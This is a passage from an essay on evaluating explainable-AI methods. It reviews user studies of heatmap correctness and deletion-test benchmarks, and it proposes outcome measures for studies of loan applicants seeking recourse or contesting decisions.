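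*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* has seven authors, five of whom work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The results do little to promote explanations, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain them. The affiliation is more relevant to the choice of outcomes, because a company that employs analysts would want to know about accuracy, speed, confidence and clarity.

### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

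With real models, researchers rarely know how correct an explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the model and its explanations. They showed 200 online participants a series of jagged curves and asked them to predict whether an AI system would put each one in Class A or Class B. The simulated system chose A if one short stretch of the curve had a peak and B if it had a dip. The stretch was in a different place each time, and the rest of the curve had peaks and dips of similar size, so participants couldn't find it by eye.

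A heatmap highlighted the stretch without revealing the answer. Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Each participant worked at one of these levels, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the rule |
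| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Reducing correctness from 100% to 70% clearly harmed people's ability to predict the system. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive: accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Baer and colleagues had set 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as the limit for a negligible loss. The interval includes both no loss and a loss well beyond that limit, so the result is not evidence that an explanation can be 15% wrong without doing harm.

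The interval is wide mainly because accuracy varied so much among participants with fully correct heatmaps. Of these 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. An average over two such different groups is hard to estimate precisely with about 50 people in each condition.

Accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%, so Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But participants at 70% were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A steady decline that stopped at the level of guessing would produce much the same numbers.

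Some participants predicted well but could not say how. Of the 23 successful participants with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one, such as the general trend of the curve, and two named none. They may have learned from the practice curves which highlighted shapes went with which class, as native speakers recognise a grammatical sentence without knowing the rule. Others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. For example, someone who noticed a peak might have called it an upward trend, which the researchers would have marked as wrong.

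A developer who can predict her model's outputs but misidentifies the pattern it uses may try to fix the wrong thing.

Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to either ability. Among participants shown heatmaps that were only 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully correct heatmaps. The ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a reason for caution about the clarity ratings in the fraud experiment, because people may call an explanation clear even when it has taught them little.

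### How both results can be true

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for an earlier experiment, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied up to 15 images with a classifier's outputs and, in most conditions, heatmaps. They then predicted its outputs for new images without heatmaps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background of the image, another sorted leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and a third often confused two species of fox.

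Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so 1 means no improvement. In the husky task, GradCAM scored 1.34 and the plain gradient 1.06. In the leaf task, the plain gradient scored 1.13 and GradCAM 1.10. Hancox-Li and Kumar's argument depends on rankings reversing like this, but the difference in the leaf task is too small to prove much, and both tasks used the same kind of participant. In the fox task, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap can show that the classifier used the ears, but not which ear shape it associates with each fox.

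Deletion scores didn't predict which methods would help. If anything, the methods with the best scores were among the least useful in the two tasks where heatmaps helped at all. This is a correlation across six methods whose heatmaps also differ in appearance and complexity, so it doesn't show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. Colin and colleagues also note that methods tend to score better on a deletion test when they use the same baseline as the test, which may account for part of the zero variant's lead in the fraud experiment.

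Baer and colleagues found that large losses of correctness harm understanding, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that better scores aren't associated with higher clarity or confidence. These findings are compatible because the first experiment varied the amount of error in one kind of explanation, while the second compared explanations that answer different questions.

If the software at Ana's bank showed her debts counting against her, when they put her at no disadvantage compared with the average applicant, a loan officer who learned from many such explanations would form a false picture of the formula. Baer and colleagues' shifted heatmaps contain this kind of error. But Ana's interventional and observational scores are both correct answers to different questions. A deletion test may rank one higher, but that doesn't make the other a damaged version of it, or give any reason to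 expect the loan officer to find the higher-ranked one clearer.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Participants in one had to predict a model's output, while those in the other had to judge a case and say how they felt about it. An analyst can use a customer's records to judge a payment correctly even if she can't predict the model's output, and she can find an explanation clear but still misjudge the payment.

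A benchmark can therefore help developers reject bad methods even if it can't rank good ones by how useful they are to people. When KernelSHAP found the relevant parts of a sequence no better than chance in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test, a developer had good reason to expect trouble with sequences of that kind. But a difference of a few hundredths on a deletion test gives her little reason to think her users will prefer the method with the better score. Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that users learn from a method's explanations, since many of Baer and colleagues' participants learned almost nothing from perfect heatmaps.

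### The values in user studies

Even if a benchmark predicted clarity ratings perfectly, Hancox-Li and Kumar could still ask to whom clarity is desirable. User studies improve on guesses about what helps people by observing it, but researchers still decide what counts as help.

Clarity and confidence can benefit the organisation that provides an explanation more than the person who depends on it. Ben and Cara might well rate their bank's smoothed explanations as clear, even though acting on them would lead to another refusal. A fraud department may want analysts who commit to a decision, while a customer whose payment is under review would prefer an analyst who hesitates when the evidence is weak. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend the conditional variant for its clarity but also warn against it for inflating confidence, so anyone who has to choose must decide which effect matters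 more.

Faster reviews save the company money and help honest customers whose payments the analyst releases sooner. But they harm an honest customer if the analyst saves time by skipping the record that would have cleared her.

Even accuracy involves a choice, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose analysts make ten mistakes in 100 reviews with each of two explanation methods. With the first, they miss eight frauds and block two honest customers. With the second, they miss two frauds and block eight honest customers. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the bank and its honest customers may disagree about which method is better.

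The ability to predict a model's outputs seems more neutral, and Colin and colleagues treat it as equivalent to understanding the model. It is valuable to a developer or an auditor, but also to a fraudster who wants to know which payments will go through. Ana gains less from it because she already knows that the bank refused her.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned against relying on simplified tasks and participants' own opinions. A more demanding measure is appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept a model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of it, 20 of which used novices, and found no agreement on how to measure it. Even with better measurement, somebody would still have to decide how many rejections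 of good advice are as bad as one acceptance of bad advice.

These choices are at least easier to see than the ones in a faithfulness formula. A manager who reads that an explanation made analysts faster knows roughly what that means and can ask whether customers would want it. She is much less likely to ask what replaced the deleted features in a deletion test.

### What a study of applicants would measure

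None of the four experiments tested people subject to a model's decisions. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists. The participants in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment judged other people's cases, and most of them knew machine learning well. The other two experiments used laypeople, but a layperson paid £3 to sort curves is in a very different position from someone whose bank has refused her a loan.

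A study of applicants would need to measure different outcomes depending on whether the bank's decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. A person who seeks recourse, which is what Ana needs, accepts the decision and wants to change her circumstances so that the next one is different. A person who contests a decision, as Dina has grounds to do, thinks it was wrong and wants evidence that will overturn it.

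For people like Dina, researchers could count how many applicants with a wrong entry in their records find it, dispute it and get the decision reversed. They would also need to count how many applicants with correct records waste time on a dispute, because a notice that made everyone suspicious would do well on the first count. A laboratory version could use fictional files with planted errors, as Kaur and colleagues did with data scientists.

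Such a study should compare explanations with other kinds of information. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME and counterfactual explanations can at best show that the model makes mistakes on cases near the applicant's, which is weak evidence that it made one in hers. A wrong entry in her data, a relevant fact that the model ignored, or an equally well-supported model that would have approved her is much stronger evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that an applicant might also use information about the model's uncertainty, which isn't really an explanation. A copy of the data the bank used would probably help Dina more than any ranking of her features, and a trial could test that.

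A study of people like Ana would measure whether they can name a change that they could make and that would lead to approval. Part of this can be tested without participants. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that standard explanation methods in consumer finance can give applicants "reasons without recourse", by highlighting features that they can't change or that wouldn't get them the loan if changed. But Ana's file doesn't show that she would have to leave her job to earn another $800 a month.

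In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) ask people to rate seven statements, including that the information helps them correct misunderstandings about their situation and that it shows them at least one feasible action. They had 165 Mechanical Turk workers judge explanations of imaginary decisions about loans and employees, and the workers rated explanations that recommended specific steps as the most actionable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure perceived actionability, since nobody had to take the steps. Baer and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that people who say they know what to do are right.

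Applicants could help choose the outcomes as well. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports a survey of recent applicants, who were interested in what the successful candidates were like and the main factors that set them apart. It also cites earlier experiments in which rejected applicants learned how their test scores compared with those of successful candidates. These applicants thought the process was fairer but thought less of themselves. If researchers measured only perceived fairness or only self-esteem, their choice would determine whether they recommended sharing the scores.

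The most useful outcomes would take months to observe, because Ana needs time to find a better-paid job, build up tenure and apply again. Researchers would have to randomly give similar applicants different notices and follow them through their next applications. They should also track whether approved applicants repay their loans, because if they measured only approval, a notice that helped Ana get a loan she couldn't repay would count as a success.
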